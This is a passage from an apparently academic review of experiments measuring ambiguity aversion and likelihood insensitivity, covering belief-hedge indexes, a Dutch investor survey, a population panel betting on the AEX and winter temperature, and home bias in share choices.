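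Another possibility is that students did not see the virus treatment as ambiguous. The median student valued supplements against one, three, five, seven and nine viruses at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, which is the number of covered viruses divided by ten. (The extra 0.005 in the table comes from taking the midpoint between two rows.) The known treatment was also stated as a success rate in percent, whereas students compared the urn with numbers of balls. They may have treated the virus question as arithmetic, with a known chance of one in ten for each virus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real patients rarely face such symmetry.

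If the median student was neutral, the insensitivity index of 0.34 must come from other students who were far from neutral. The fitted line gives a matching probability of about 0.22 for one virus, twice the median. All three families also fit worse for viruses than for the urn with money, although Li and colleagues cite the fit as a sign of less noise. This pattern would arise if many students calculated and some responded weakly to likelihood.

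Some students did the treatments in the order weeks, money, years, viruses, districts, and others in the order viruses, years, money, weeks, districts. If the two groups were of similar size, the four treatments other than districts had the same average position, so practice cannot explain why sensitivity was better for the viruses than for the urn. The districts always came last, because the researchers feared that the emotions they aroused would affect the other choices. Practice could therefore account for some of the gain in sensitivity from the urn to the districts.

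The districts are also a weak example of a natural source, because the researchers deliberately withheld the answer, as with an urn, and added a photo designed to please. Warm feelings could explain why students disliked these bets less, but they less readily explain why students were better at telling three districts from seven. The fall in insensitivity is therefore the more interesting finding.

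### A later comparison of urns with natural events

In *Testing Source Influence on Ambiguity Reaction*, Lotito, Maffioletti and Santoni (2023) used belief hedges to measure the attitudes of 133 students in Rome, in May 2022, toward an urn and toward real events with no built-in symmetry. Each student bet on one of three topics: the number of new Covid-19 cases, the interest rate spread on government bonds, or the result of a football match. The table gives the average indexes, with the Italian and French versions of each topic combined.

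| Topic | Students | Aversion, urn | Aversion, topic | Insensitivity, urn | Insensitivity, topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases | 42 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Interest rate spread | 45 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Football | 46 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

As in the Rotterdam experiment, the urn produced more aversion than the other sources, but the difference held for only two of the three topics, and Lotito and colleagues call this partial evidence in the version published in 2024. The insensitivity result is the reverse of the Rotterdam one, with students less sensitive to likelihood for the real events than for the urn. After correction for multiple comparisons, the direct comparisons of insensitivity were significant at the 5 percent level only for the interest rate spread. The other support comes from tests of an ordering that the researchers chose after seeing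 the medians, which makes a significant result easier to get.

The Roman urn was only partly ambiguous, because it copied Ellsberg's single urn with 30 red balls and 60 of two other colours. The chance of winning was therefore known to be one third for a bet on red and two thirds for a bet against it. If students valued these two bets at their known chances, one of the three pairs of bets that make up each index added nothing to it, and indexes calculated from the unknown colours alone would be one and a half times as high. Across all 133 students, aversion for the urn would then rise from 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the real events, and insensitivity would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, the same as for the real events.

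Comparisons with "the urn" are difficult partly because it is not one fixed source. Li, Fairley and Fenneman surveyed 69 experiments and found four ways of producing ambiguity in an Ellsberg urn: the experimenter fills it, another participant fills it, or its contents come from a compound lottery or from random numbers found in nature. They warn that this makes results hard to compare across studies. The method of measurement may matter even more. The fitted lines for the eight-colour urn of 2011, where students named sure amounts of money, imply an a-insensitivity of about 0.15, compared with 0.81 for the ten-colour urn in Rotterdam. That gap is larger than the one between the urn and the viruses, so whether people are found to handle natural events better or worse than "the urn" depends heavily on which urn the researchers used and how they asked about it.

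## Four investments judged by Dutch investors (2024)

The long chain of choices that revealed students' beliefs about share prices in 2011 is too demanding for a household survey. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead ask six questions about a source. They choose the bets so that the person's beliefs cancel out of the result, so researchers don't need to know them.

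### Six bets that cancel out beliefs

The researcher divides everything that could happen into three events, exactly one of which will occur. For the AEX, the main index of Amsterdam share prices, these might be a fall of 4 percent or more over the next month, a change of less than 4 percent in either direction, and a rise of 4 percent or more. The person gives a matching probability for each event and for its complement, such as "the index does not fall by 4 percent or more". If m̄s is the average for the three single events and m̄c the average for the three complements, the indexes are

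b = 1 − m̄c − m̄s

a = 1 − 3(m̄c − m̄s).

An ambiguity-neutral person's matching probabilities equal her beliefs. Her probabilities for the three events add up to 1, so they average 1/3 whatever she believes, and those for the complements add up to 2, so they average 2/3. Both indexes are then 0. Aversion lowers the matching probabilities, so the two averages add up to less than 1. Insensitivity brings the averages closer together, and index a reaches 1 when the person values single events and complements equally on average.

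Suppose two people have the same attitude to the AEX, with matching probabilities on the line 0.2 + 0.5p. One expects the index to rise and the other expects it to fall.

| | Large fall | Small change | Large rise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's belief | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| Matching probability, event | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.367 |
| Matching probability, complement | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.533 |
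| Second person's belief | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.333 |
| Matching probability, event | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.367 |
| Matching probability, complement | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.533 |

For both people, b is 1 − 0.533 − 0.367 = 0.10 and a is 1 − 3 × 0.167 = 0.50, the same values that follow from the line. If they had been asked only about a large rise, the second person would have looked far more averse to ambiguity, because she values that bet the same as a known 25 percent chance of winning, while the first person values it the same as a 45 percent chance.

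Measuring ambiguity aversion alone requires only one event and its complement, which Tversky and Wakker used to define source preference. Measuring insensitivity requires at least three events, because with only two, each is the other's complement and there are no larger events to compare with the single ones.

### Larger hedges and their limits

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Belief hedges* which sets of bets have this property. The name comes from finance, where an investor hedges by combining positions whose risks offset each other. In a belief hedge, first, every possible outcome must appear in exactly half of the events, which fixes the average probability at one half. Second, the total size of the events that contain an outcome must be the same for every outcome, where an event's size is the share of the basic events it covers. Without the second condition,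 a person who shifted her belief towards an outcome that appears mostly in small events would seem to have become less sensitive.

The simplest larger hedge consists of n basic events and their complements. The formula for b stays the same, and a becomes 1 − (m̄c − m̄s) × n/(n − 2). In Baillon and his co-authors' example, a player in a game bets on which of six effort levels her partner will choose. Her matching probabilities average 0.267 for the single levels and 0.65 for the complements, so b is 0.08 and a is 0.43. A larger hedge takes more questions but yields enough answers to estimate her beliefs.

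Beliefs cancel out of the indexes a and b exactly only if the matching probabilities lie on a straight line. If they follow Prelec's curve with α = 0.65 and β = 1, someone who considers the three events equally likely has a = 0.32 and b = 0.08. With beliefs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the same curve gives a = 0.20 and b = 0.04. An investor with the same attitude to two assets could therefore have different indexes for them if she is much surer about one. Baillon and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for practical purposes and recommend avoiding events with probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95.

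A belief hedge also cannot make a non-uniform source uniform. Suppose the balls in Ellsberg's urn of 30 red and 60 black or yellow balls are numbered 1 to 90, with the red balls numbered 1 to 30. If the three events are "red", "not red and odd" and "not red and even", each has a known chance of one third, and the indexes will suggest neutrality. If the events are the three colours, the same person may show both aversion and insensitivity.

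### The survey

In April and May 2018, the economists Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg, Mitchell and Peijnenburg put these questions to members of a Dutch household panel who owned shares, investment funds, bonds or options, about 15 percent of the panel. They published the results in 2024. Of these investors, 295 gave complete and valid answers. Their average age was 61, a quarter were women, and their median household financial wealth was about €84,000.

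Each investor judged four assets: the AEX, the MSCI World index of international shares, Bitcoin, and a company share the investor had named as familiar. Only 55 percent could name a familiar share, and the rest judged Philips, a well-known Dutch electronics company. The cutoffs between the three events were a monthly rise or fall of 4 percent for the two indexes, 8 percent for the single share and 30 percent for Bitcoin. The researchers chose wider ranges for the more volatile assets so that none of the events would be very unlikely.

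The researchers inferred the investors' matching probabilities from lists of choices with a prize of €15. They randomised the order of the assets and of the six events. They told each investor at the start that one of their choices would count for real money. The panel's administrators paid out a month later, when they knew the price changes.

| Asset | Mean aversion b | Mean insensitivity a, all answers | Mean a, only values from 0 to 1 | Share with a above 1 |
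|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar share | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 22.4% |
| AEX | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 26.1% |
| MSCI World | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 22.7% |
| Bitcoin | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 25.1% |

### Aversion barely depended on the asset

Average aversion ranged only from 0.16 to 0.21, and a joint test did not reject equal means for the four assets at the 5 percent level (p = 0.057). Investors were more averse to the MSCI World index than to the familiar share (p = 0.009) and the AEX (p = 0.042), as home bias would suggest. But a standard correction for the six possible pairwise comparisons raises the smaller p-value to 0.054. If there is a difference, it is about 0.05, while individual investors' aversion indexes had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

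About 58 percent of investors were ambiguity averse, 30 percent were ambiguity seeking, and the other 12 percent had indexes that did not differ significantly from zero. These shares were similar for all four assets, and largely the same people were averse each time. Correlations between ambiguity aversion for different assets ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, and a single factor explained 77 percent of the variation in the four indexes. The researchers concluded that ambiguity aversion toward investments mostly reflects a single underlying preference.

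### Insensitivity depended on it more

An index a above 1 violates monotonicity, because it means that the investor valued the single events more highly on average than their complements, although each complement contains two of the single events. Depending on the asset, 22 to 26 percent of investors had such an index. Another 5 to 13 percent had a negative index, which means that they responded too strongly to likelihood.

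Index a can be interpreted as perceived ambiguity only when it lies between 0 and 1, so the researchers dropped all other values from their main analysis of insensitivity. In the remaining data, mean perceived ambiguity was lower for the familiar share (0.64) than for the other three assets (0.72 to 0.75), and the test rejected equal means (p = 0.003). Correlations between assets ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, and the first factor explained about 60 percent of the variation.

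The factor percentages follow from the correlations, so they are not separate evidence. If every pair of four measures has correlation r, the first factor explains (1 + 3r)/4 of the variance, which is 77 percent for r = 0.69 and 59 percent for r = 0.45.

The difference in averages comes entirely from the familiar share. Investors seemed to perceive about as much ambiguity in Bitcoin as in the AEX, which is surprising if index a measures how well people understand an asset. But among investors who judged the single share, those who had named it themselves had an index 0.18 lower than those who judged Philips (p < 0.001). People who can name a listed company may be more sensitive to likelihood in general, so familiarity may not be the only cause of this gap.

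Other results also connect knowledge with sensitivity. Investors with more education and financial literacy perceived less ambiguity but were not significantly less averse to it. The researchers also surveyed 230 people who owned no financial assets. These people were significantly less sensitive than the investors (average a of 0.86 against 0.79) but not significantly more averse (0.20 against 0.18). Heath and Tversky's competence hypothesis, that people like betting on subjects they know, would predict a difference in aversion.

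### How much of the variation is personal

The researchers split the variation in each index into four parts: what an investor's observed characteristics explain, what is stable for an investor across all four assets, what is specific to an investor and one asset, and a remainder that they call error. The table shows each part's percentage in their fullest model, which includes age, education, income, wealth, financial literacy and attitudes to known risks.

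| Part of the variation | Aversion b | Insensitivity a, only values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed characteristics (and average differences between assets) | 23% | 14% |
| Other stable differences between investors | 47% | 30% |
| Specific to investor and asset | 5% | 8% |
| Error | 25% | 47% |

The model estimates an asset-specific part of ambiguity aversion only for Bitcoin, and an asset-specific part of insensitivity only for Bitcoin and the familiar share. With four measurements per investor, it could not estimate a specific part for every asset.

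The researchers regard 23 percent as a clear improvement on studies with urns. In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries with urns of eight numbered balls, and their best model explained only 3 percent of the differences between individuals. They suspected that urns that conspicuously lack information produce inconsistent answers, and suggested using more natural sources.

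The natural sources may not account for all of the improvement, however. Demographic and economic characteristics explained only 6 percent of the variation in investors' aversion. Adding financial literacy and attitudes to known risks, mainly risk aversion, explained the other 17 points. The investors revealed their risk attitudes on similar choice lists, in the same session and for the same prize, so a habit of choosing the safe-looking side of a list would raise the measures of both risk and ambiguity aversion. In the urn study, l'Haridon and colleagues also used a noisier method. They computed ambiguity aversion as the difference between two certainty equivalents, and they acknowledge that the errors in both may accumulate.

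### Who owns the assets

If the indexes capture real attitudes, they should help to predict what people invest in. In a model of ownership that pooled the familiar share, MSCI World funds and cryptocurrencies, an increase from 0 to 1 in index a, which measures insensitivity, was associated with a 4.3 percentage point lower probability of owning the asset (p = 0.005). The corresponding difference for aversion was 3.5 points (p = 0.060). With controls for education, financial literacy and other characteristics, the difference for insensitivity fell to 2.9 points and was significant only at the 10 percent level. Dimmock and colleagues had similarly found, using urns, that people with higher a-insensitivity were less likely to participate in the stock market.

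The evidence is weak for two of the three assets. About 30 percent of the investors owned their familiar share, but only seven people (2.4 percent) owned cryptocurrencies and four (1.4 percent) owned an MSCI World fund. Nobody owned a fund that tracked the AEX. When the researchers analysed each asset separately, insensitivity was significantly related to owning MSCI World funds and cryptocurrencies but not to owning the familiar share, the one asset with enough owners for a reliable estimate. Aversion was related only to owning cryptocurrencies. Even a reliable relation would not show whether attitudes affect ownership or ownership affects attitudes, because people learn about an asset by owning it.

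### Are the two indexes equally reliable?

The researchers concluded that ambiguity aversion depends on the person, while perceived ambiguity depends on both the person and the source. But noise also lowers correlations, and the survey's evidence suggests that index a is noisier than index b.

The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely an investor's values for the four assets agree, was 0.69 for aversion across all 1,180 measurements. For insensitivity (a), it was 0.45 across the 794 values between 0 and 1. With every value included, as for aversion, the correlation for insensitivity fell to 0.16 and the error share rose to 75 percent. Most of this drop must come from mistakes, since the values outside that range are largely ones that no theory of ambiguity can explain.

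Index a is also noisier than index b. Both use the same six answers, but b averages them while a multiplies a difference between averages by three. If the answers contain independent errors of equal size, the error in a has three times the standard deviation of the error in b. The investors' indexes had fairly similar standard deviations, about 0.5 for b and 0.5 to 0.64 for a, so careless answers would distort a, the measure of insensitivity, much more than b.

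By the same arithmetic, aversion may depend on the asset somewhat more than the decomposition suggests. If independent errors in the answers caused all of the 75 percent error in the unfiltered index a, they would account for only about a tenth of the variation in b, but the model attributes a quarter of that variation to error. The difference must come from something that moves an investor's answers about one asset up or down together, such as a careless run of similar answers or a real dislike of that asset.

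Dropping values outside the range from 0 to 1 does not remove every inattentive investor. Someone who switches at the same row of every list, say at 35 percent, has an index a of exactly 1 and an index b of 0.30 for all four assets. The median a was 1.00 for both the AEX and Bitcoin, and about a quarter of investors were above 1, so roughly another quarter must have been at 1 or just below it. Some of them may have been unable to tell the events apart, but a habit of switching at the same row would produce the same answers and make their aversion seem perfectly stable across assets.

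The results were similar when the researchers excluded people who chose the same option in every row of a list, and when they excluded 30 people who spent less than ten minutes on the questions. Neither check would catch someone who always switched near the middle of a list.

The layout of the lists also affects measured sensitivity. In another experiment with belief hedges, people who always switched in the middle got matching probabilities of 35 percent for single events and 70 percent for complements, so they appeared almost perfectly sensitive. Only 4 to 10 percent of the answers violated monotonicity.

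The laboratory results suggest that index a can be reliable when people pay attention. In the first version of the article that introduced the method, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured Rotterdam students' attitudes to the AEX twice in one session. The two measurements correlated at 0.76 for aversion and 0.77 for insensitivity in the group without time pressure, and at 0.89 and 0.70 in the group with a time limit on the first measurement. Time pressure raised insensitivity but did not change aversion. Without time pressure, the students' average a was about 0.15, compared with 0.83 for the AEX in the survey. The students bet on changes over about 25 minutes and the investors on changes over a month, which may explain part of the difference.

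If the survey's filtered index a had a reliability of 0.7, similar to the laboratory figure, an observed correlation of 0.45 between assets would imply a true correlation of about 0.64, and there would be real differences in how investors' sensitivity changes from asset to asset. If its reliability were only 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.90, and an investor's sensitivity would be almost as general a trait as aversion seems to be. The survey measured each asset only once, so its data cannot show which reliability is closer to the truth. Measurement error is less likely to explain the lower average for the familiar share, because random errors do not usually favour one asset.

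### Four assets with much in common

Even if aversion is stable across these four assets, they may be too similar to show that it is stable across sources in general. All four are investments whose prices can rise or fall, and the questions about them were nearly identical. Because the researchers fitted the ranges to each asset's volatility, an investor who knew little about any of them saw the same three outcomes each time under a different name, and could reasonably treat all four as one source.

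The Rotterdam experiment used more varied sources (urns, Indian districts and viruses), and students' aversion to the urn was only weakly related to their aversion to the other two.

The researchers made one comparison outside finance, using 126 investors from the Dutch sample whose attitudes Dimmock and colleagues had measured with urns. Average aversion was 0.14 for the urn and 0.18 for the four investments, while perceived ambiguity was 0.35 and about 0.71. They took this as further evidence that perceived ambiguity depends on the source and aversion hardly does. But the two groups were different people who answered differently designed questions. The Rotterdam students also had an insensitivity of 0.81 for an urn, higher than the investors' average for Bitcoin after the researchers dropped the extreme values. A fairer test would measure the same people more than once on both a financial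 source and a clearly different one.

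## The stock market and winter temperature in a Dutch population panel (2025)

Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, offered the same people bets on the same share index every six months for two and a half years, and once added bets on the weather. The panel can partly separate noise from real differences between sources, which the investor survey could not do because it measured each person only once, and only on financial assets. The paper is still a discussion paper, with a first version from April 2021 and the latest from March 2025, and von Gaudecker's *Research* page lists it as ongoing work.

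### Bets on the AEX and on the coming winter

The participants belong to the LISS panel, a sample of Dutch households drawn from the population register, and answer surveys online. The researchers invited the person in each household who makes the financial decisions. They ran six waves between November 2018 and May 2021 and analysed 2,177 people who gave usable answers in at least two of them. Their average age was 57, and only 20 percent owned shares, funds, bonds or similar assets.

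In each question, people chose between a bet on the AEX and a wheel of fortune with a known chance of winning, either of which could win them €20. The wheel's chance started at 50 percent, then fell when they chose the wheel and rose when they chose the AEX. Three or four choices were enough to determine a person's matching probability to within ten percentage points.

The bets were on how much €1,000 invested in the AEX would be worth six months later. The three basic events were more than €1,100, less than €950, and anything in between. These events and their complements form a belief hedge. A seventh event, more than €1,000, came first because it is the easiest to understand.

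In November 2019, people answered seven more questions about the average temperature in the Netherlands over the coming December, January and February, compared with the previous five winters. The basic events were that the winter would be more than 1 degree warmer, more than half a degree colder, or anything in between. Over the previous twenty years, these events had occurred 23, 27 and 50 percent of the time, almost the same as the 24, 28 and 48 percent for the AEX events.

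### A straight line plus random error

In a typical wave, 55 percent of people violated monotonicity at least once. About 24 percent of people valued "between €950 and €1,100" more than "€1,100 or less", but only 10 percent did so for "less than €950". People thought that outcomes between €950 and €1,100 had been far more common in the past than outcomes below €950, so the probability of the middle range was closer to that of "€1,100 or less" and random errors could reverse the order more easily.

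Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore added a random error to the neo-additive line:

m(E) = c + s·P(E) + ε

Here m(E) is the matching probability, P(E) is the a-neutral probability, and ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The insensitivity index is a = 1 − s, as before. The paper's aversion parameter is (1 − s − 2c)/2, half of index b. Its average of 0.034 for the AEX corresponds to b = 0.07, well below the Dutch investors' 0.17 for the same stock index.

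Suppose a person's matching probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.55 for the three basic events and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.35 for their complements. The belief-hedge formula gives her an insensitivity, a, of 1.10, as if a bet became less attractive when its chance of winning rose. The model restricts a to values between 0 and 1, so it treats any departure from a rising or flat line as error.

Adding the error term lowers the average a from 0.80, the value from the belief-hedge formulas, to 0.58. The formulas give an a above 1 for a quarter of the observations. They also imply beliefs below 0 or above 1 for four in ten observations. The model keeps beliefs between 0 and 1, so fitting people whose answers vary widely takes a steeper line, which probably explains some of the drop in a.

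The estimates for any one person are rough, because the researchers estimate six quantities (c, s, σ and three probabilities) from seven answers per wave. The restrictions therefore partly determine how much of someone's behaviour counts as error and how much as insensitivity.

The model still did better than the formulas in one test. Some participants had to make an extra choice at the end because the question drawn for payment had not come up earlier. The model predicted these choices with a mean squared error of 0.107, against 0.114 for the formulas. Among people whose value of a exceeded 1 under the formulas, the error was 0.145 for the model and 0.168 for the formulas.

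### Correcting for measurement error

According to the online appendix by von Gaudecker and colleagues (2025), the average correlation between waves was 0.28 for people's ambiguity aversion about the AEX and 0.37 for their insensitivity. Such low correlations could mean that people's attitudes change, or that each wave measures a fixed attitude badly.

Suppose a researcher uses one measurement to predict another. The measurement X is the person's true attitude T plus an error e. If the true attitudes are related with a slope of β, the slope she finds is

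β × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)),

which is smaller than β whenever there is error. This shrinkage is called attenuation. If 30 percent of the variation in X comes from true differences between people and β is 1, she will find a slope of 0.30 and may wrongly conclude that attitudes hardly last.

A third measurement Z from another wave, which economists call an instrument, solves the problem if its error is uncorrelated with the errors in the other two. Z is then related to the other two only through the true attitude, so Cov(Y, Z) = β × Var(T) and Cov(X, Z) = Var(T), where Y is the measurement to be predicted. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives β. Von Gaudecker and colleagues predicted each of the last three waves from each of the first three, using another of the first three as the instrument, and pooled all the combinations.

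| Parameter | Later AEX from earlier AEX, raw | Corrected | Winter temperature from AEX, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Insensitivity | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Size of error σ | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

After correction, the coefficients over time lie between 0.95 and 0.99, and none differs significantly from 1. Adding controls such as age, education, wealth and numeracy changes them little.

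The ordinary correlation between people's aversion in two different waves averaged 0.27 when both waves were among the first three, and also 0.27 when one was among the first three and the other among the last three. For insensitivity, the two averages were 0.38 and 0.37. Each person seems to have a lasting attitude that does not fade over two years, and another component that disappears within six months.

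The correction counts all of that second part as measurement error, but some of it may be real change in attitude. A person who is anxious about money one November and more relaxed by May may have been more averse in November. The coefficients show that the lasting part of an attitude is stable, and for aversion that part makes up less than a third of the variation in a single measurement.

The averages barely moved either, even in May 2020, shortly after the pandemic had caused large swings in share prices. Beliefs had clearly changed since November 2019. The average matching probability rose from 0.35 to 0.43 for a fall below €950 and dropped from 0.49 to 0.43 for a value above €1,000. Yet average b rose only from 0.07 to 0.08 and average a from 0.59 to 0.60. This is good evidence that the method separates attitudes from beliefs in practice.

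### Four types of people

Because attitudes to the AEX were stable, the researchers could estimate one set of parameters per person from all the waves together. They then used an algorithm to sort people with similar parameters into four groups. The table gives each group's averages, with aversion converted to index b.

| Type | Share of people | Aversion b | Insensitivity a | Error σ | Tertiary education | Own risky assets |
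|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near ambiguity neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 56% | 31% |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 33% | 8% |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 38% | 21% |
| High noise | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 28% | 13% |

The high-noise group is the oldest, with an average age of 65, and scores lowest on numeracy. The error term matters most for these people. The belief-hedge formulas put their average insensitivity at 1.00, which would mean they cannot tell likely from unlikely events at all, but much of their behaviour is erratic.

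People of the averse type were 23 percentage points less likely to own risky assets than people of the near-neutral type. The gap fell to about 8 points after the researchers controlled for wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other characteristics. Official tax records on people's assets gave similar results. The differences between the near-neutral type and the other two types shrank to 2 and 5 points with controls and were no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

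The number of types is a judgement call, since one standard criterion favoured three and another favoured fourteen. People also vary a lot within each type.

### From share prices to the weather

People were slightly less averse to ambiguity about winter temperature than about the AEX, with an average b of 0.04 against 0.07. They were also slightly less sensitive to likelihood, with an average a of 0.63 against 0.58. Both differences are statistically significant but small compared with the variation between people, which has a standard deviation of about 0.3 for both indexes.

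Von Gaudecker and colleagues tested whether the same people were averse or insensitive for both sources by predicting each person's parameters for winter temperature from their AEX parameters in the same wave. The raw coefficient was 0.69 for aversion and 0.35 for insensitivity. The coefficients rose to 1.04 and 0.60 when each person's AEX parameters from the other waves were used as instruments.

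For aversion, the corrected line is roughly (b for winter temperature) = −0.03 + 1.04 × (b for the AEX). Someone with an index of 0.20 for the AEX should have about 0.18 for winter temperature, and someone with 0 should have about −0.03, so the two people differ by about as much for temperature as for the AEX.

The line for insensitivity is (a for temperature) = 0.28 + 0.60 × (a for the AEX). Two people with indexes of 0.30 and 0.90 for the AEX should have about 0.46 and 0.82 for temperature, so people who respond well to likelihood in bets on shares lose much of that advantage in bets on temperature.

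Noise is unlikely to explain the lower coefficient, which suggests that insensitivity depends on the source. The same correction raised the coefficient for insensitivity over time to 0.97, so it would have brought this one close to 1 if people were equally sensitive to both sources. The belief-hedge formulas give a raw coefficient of only 0.14 but 0.57 after correction, so the choice between the formulas and the model affects how noisy the raw figures are but hardly affects the conclusion about sources.

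Tiredness probably doesn't explain the lower sensitivity on the temperature questions, although they always came second. People made no more mistakes on them than on the AEX questions, with 54 percent violating monotonicity at least once and an average error that was almost the same. Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, since sensitivity to the AEX did not improve from wave to wave.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion is a stable preference across domains, while people perceive different amounts of ambiguity in different domains. In the 2022 version, *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, they suggested that the insensitivity result could also mean that people trust their own probability judgments more in some domains than in others.

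### Does aversion carry over fully?

The coefficient of 1.04 is precise, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.94 to 1.14. But a coefficient of 1 is compatible with any shift in the average that affects everyone equally. The shift was small, at about 0.03, but equal to some 40 percent of the average aversion to the AEX.

People can also rank differently in their aversion to the two sources when the coefficient is 1. Suppose each person's aversion to winter temperature equals her aversion to the AEX plus a liking or dislike for weather bets that is unrelated to her aversion to the AEX. The coefficient is then exactly 1, but someone who is more averse than her neighbour to the AEX may be less averse to winter temperature.

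The panel cannot rule out a lasting attitude specific to temperature because it measured attitudes to temperature only once. Aversion to the AEX on the same day explained 39 percent of the variation in aversion to temperature. If only a quarter of the remaining 61 percent were a lasting attitude to weather, the true correlation between aversion to the two sources would be about 0.8 instead of 1. A second wave of temperature bets would show how much of that 61 percent lasts.

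The researchers asked people how well they understood the causes and effects of climate change. Among people equally averse to ambiguity about the AEX, those who rated their knowledge as very good had a b for temperature about 0.09 lower than those who rated it very poor (p < 0.05). Their insensitivity was not significantly lower. The difference in b fits the competence hypothesis of Heath and Tversky and suggests that aversion depends at least a little on the source.

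People answered both sets of questions in one session, which matters more for the raw figures than for the corrected ones. Their aversion to the AEX correlated at about 0.62 with their aversion to winter temperature on the same day, but at only 0.21 to 0.33 with their aversion to the AEX in other waves. Aversion to shares therefore predicted aversion to the weather an hour later better than it predicted aversion to shares six months later. Something about the day, such as a person's mood or a run of clicks on the wheel of fortune, affected the answers about both sources.

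Insensitivity, by contrast, correlated at about 0.36 between the two sources on the same day, and at 0.36 to 0.45 between that day's AEX measurement and those in other waves.

Much of the strong correlation between aversion to different assets in the investor survey, which measured them in a single session, may therefore have come from temporary influences that day rather than a lasting trait. Surveys that measure aversion to several sources in one sitting will tend to make it look more general than it is.

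The correction uses people's answers from other waves, so it removes anything that affected them only in November 2019, but it cannot remove lasting habits. The two sets of questions had the same layout, the same order of events and the same wheel starting at 50 percent. Someone who always leans towards the wheel, because it is easier to picture than a bet on an index or a temperature, will look equally averse to both sources in every wave. Asking about one source in a different format would show how much of the carry-over comes from the format.

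The panel also covers only two sources, and they are more alike than they seem. Both bets are about whether a number will go up, go down or stay about the same, and the cutoffs gave the events nearly the same historical frequencies. Among the 66 Rotterdam students studied by Li and colleagues, however, aversion to the urn was only weakly related to aversion to districts and viruses. If the noise was similar for all three sources, correcting for it gives correlations of about 0.4. The margin of error is wide with so few students, but 0.4 is far from full carry-over, and those sources differed from one another much more than stock prices differ from temperatures.

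## Domestic and foreign sources compared directly (2001 and 2024)

The Dutch panel compared share prices with the weather, whereas home bias involves two sources of the same kind, such as a domestic and a foreign share price. In 2008 American companies made up about 77 percent of American investors' share portfolios, far more than their proportion of the world market. Economists have pointed to exchange-rate risk, the cost of trading abroad and poorer information about foreign companies as explanations, none of which involves an attitude to ambiguity.

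*Measuring natural source dependence* (Gutierrez and Kemel, 2024) describes an investor who would rather bet on a domestic share than on a foreign one, whether the bet is on a rise or a fall. Beliefs cannot explain both preferences, because she cannot think the domestic share is both more likely to rise and more likely to fall than the foreign one. Trading costs and exchange rates cannot explain them either if the bets pay the same prize in the same currency.

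### A home bias in numbers

Abdellaoui and colleagues account for home bias by giving each share its own source function. Suppose an investor is choosing between an investment tied to a domestic share and one tied to a foreign share. Each pays €1,200 if its share rises and €900 if it doesn't, and she thinks each share has an even chance of rising. Her source function is 0.08 + 0.78p for the domestic share and 0.03 + 0.78p for the foreign one. She is equally sensitive to changes in probability for both shares, but her aversion index b is 0.06 for the domestic share and 0.16 for the foreign one.

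Her weights for a rise are then 0.47 and 0.42. If her utility equals money, the domestic investment is worth 900 + 0.47 × 300 = €1,041 to her and the foreign one €1,026, although both pay €1,050 on average. If the payoffs are reversed, so that each investment pays €1,200 when its share does not rise, the values stay the same and she still prefers the domestic investment by €15. If she valued money by its square root, both values would fall by about €5 and the gap would still be about €15. She would find the foreign share as attractive as the domestic one only if she thought it had a 56 percent chance of rising.

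An investor who prefers the domestic share both when betting on a rise and when betting on no rise must have a lower aversion index b for it than for the foreign share, because the weights of the two events add up to 1 − b. Her choices are not evidence about index a.

Real portfolios are less informative, because most investors bet only on rises. An investor whose function for the foreign share is 0.18 + 0.58p has the same aversion as the domestic line but less sensitivity. If she thinks both shares have a 60 percent chance of rising, her weights are 0.548 for the domestic share and 0.528 for the foreign one, so she too prefers the domestic share. A preference for domestic shares in portfolio data could therefore come from a difference in either aversion or sensitivity.

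### German students and stated probabilities

*What Determines the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function Under Uncertainty?* (Kilka and Weber, 2001) compared German students' attitudes to uncertainty about a domestic and a foreign share. It used Tversky and Fox's two-stage model but let the weighting of judged probabilities depend on the share, so a student could value bets on the two shares differently even if she judged them equally likely to win. Gutierrez and Kemel cite the study as evidence that people's attitudes to uncertainty differ between sources when they invest.

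The method detects differences in aversion better than differences in sensitivity because it relies on stated probabilities. Suppose a student has the same line, 0.08 + 0.78p, for both shares, but is so unsure about the foreign one that she says 0.3 when her choices reflect a probability of 0.2, and 0.7 when they reflect 0.8. Her weights for these two events, 0.236 and 0.704, give a slope of 1.17 instead of 0.78 when plotted against the stated probabilities, so she looks more sensitive to the foreign share than to the domestic one. Nothing changes at a stated probability of one half, so a difference in aversion would still be visible there. Heath and Tversky had found that doubt moves stated probabilities towards the middle in this way, so the problem is realistic for unfamiliar shares.

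### Why a gap in the indexes can mislead

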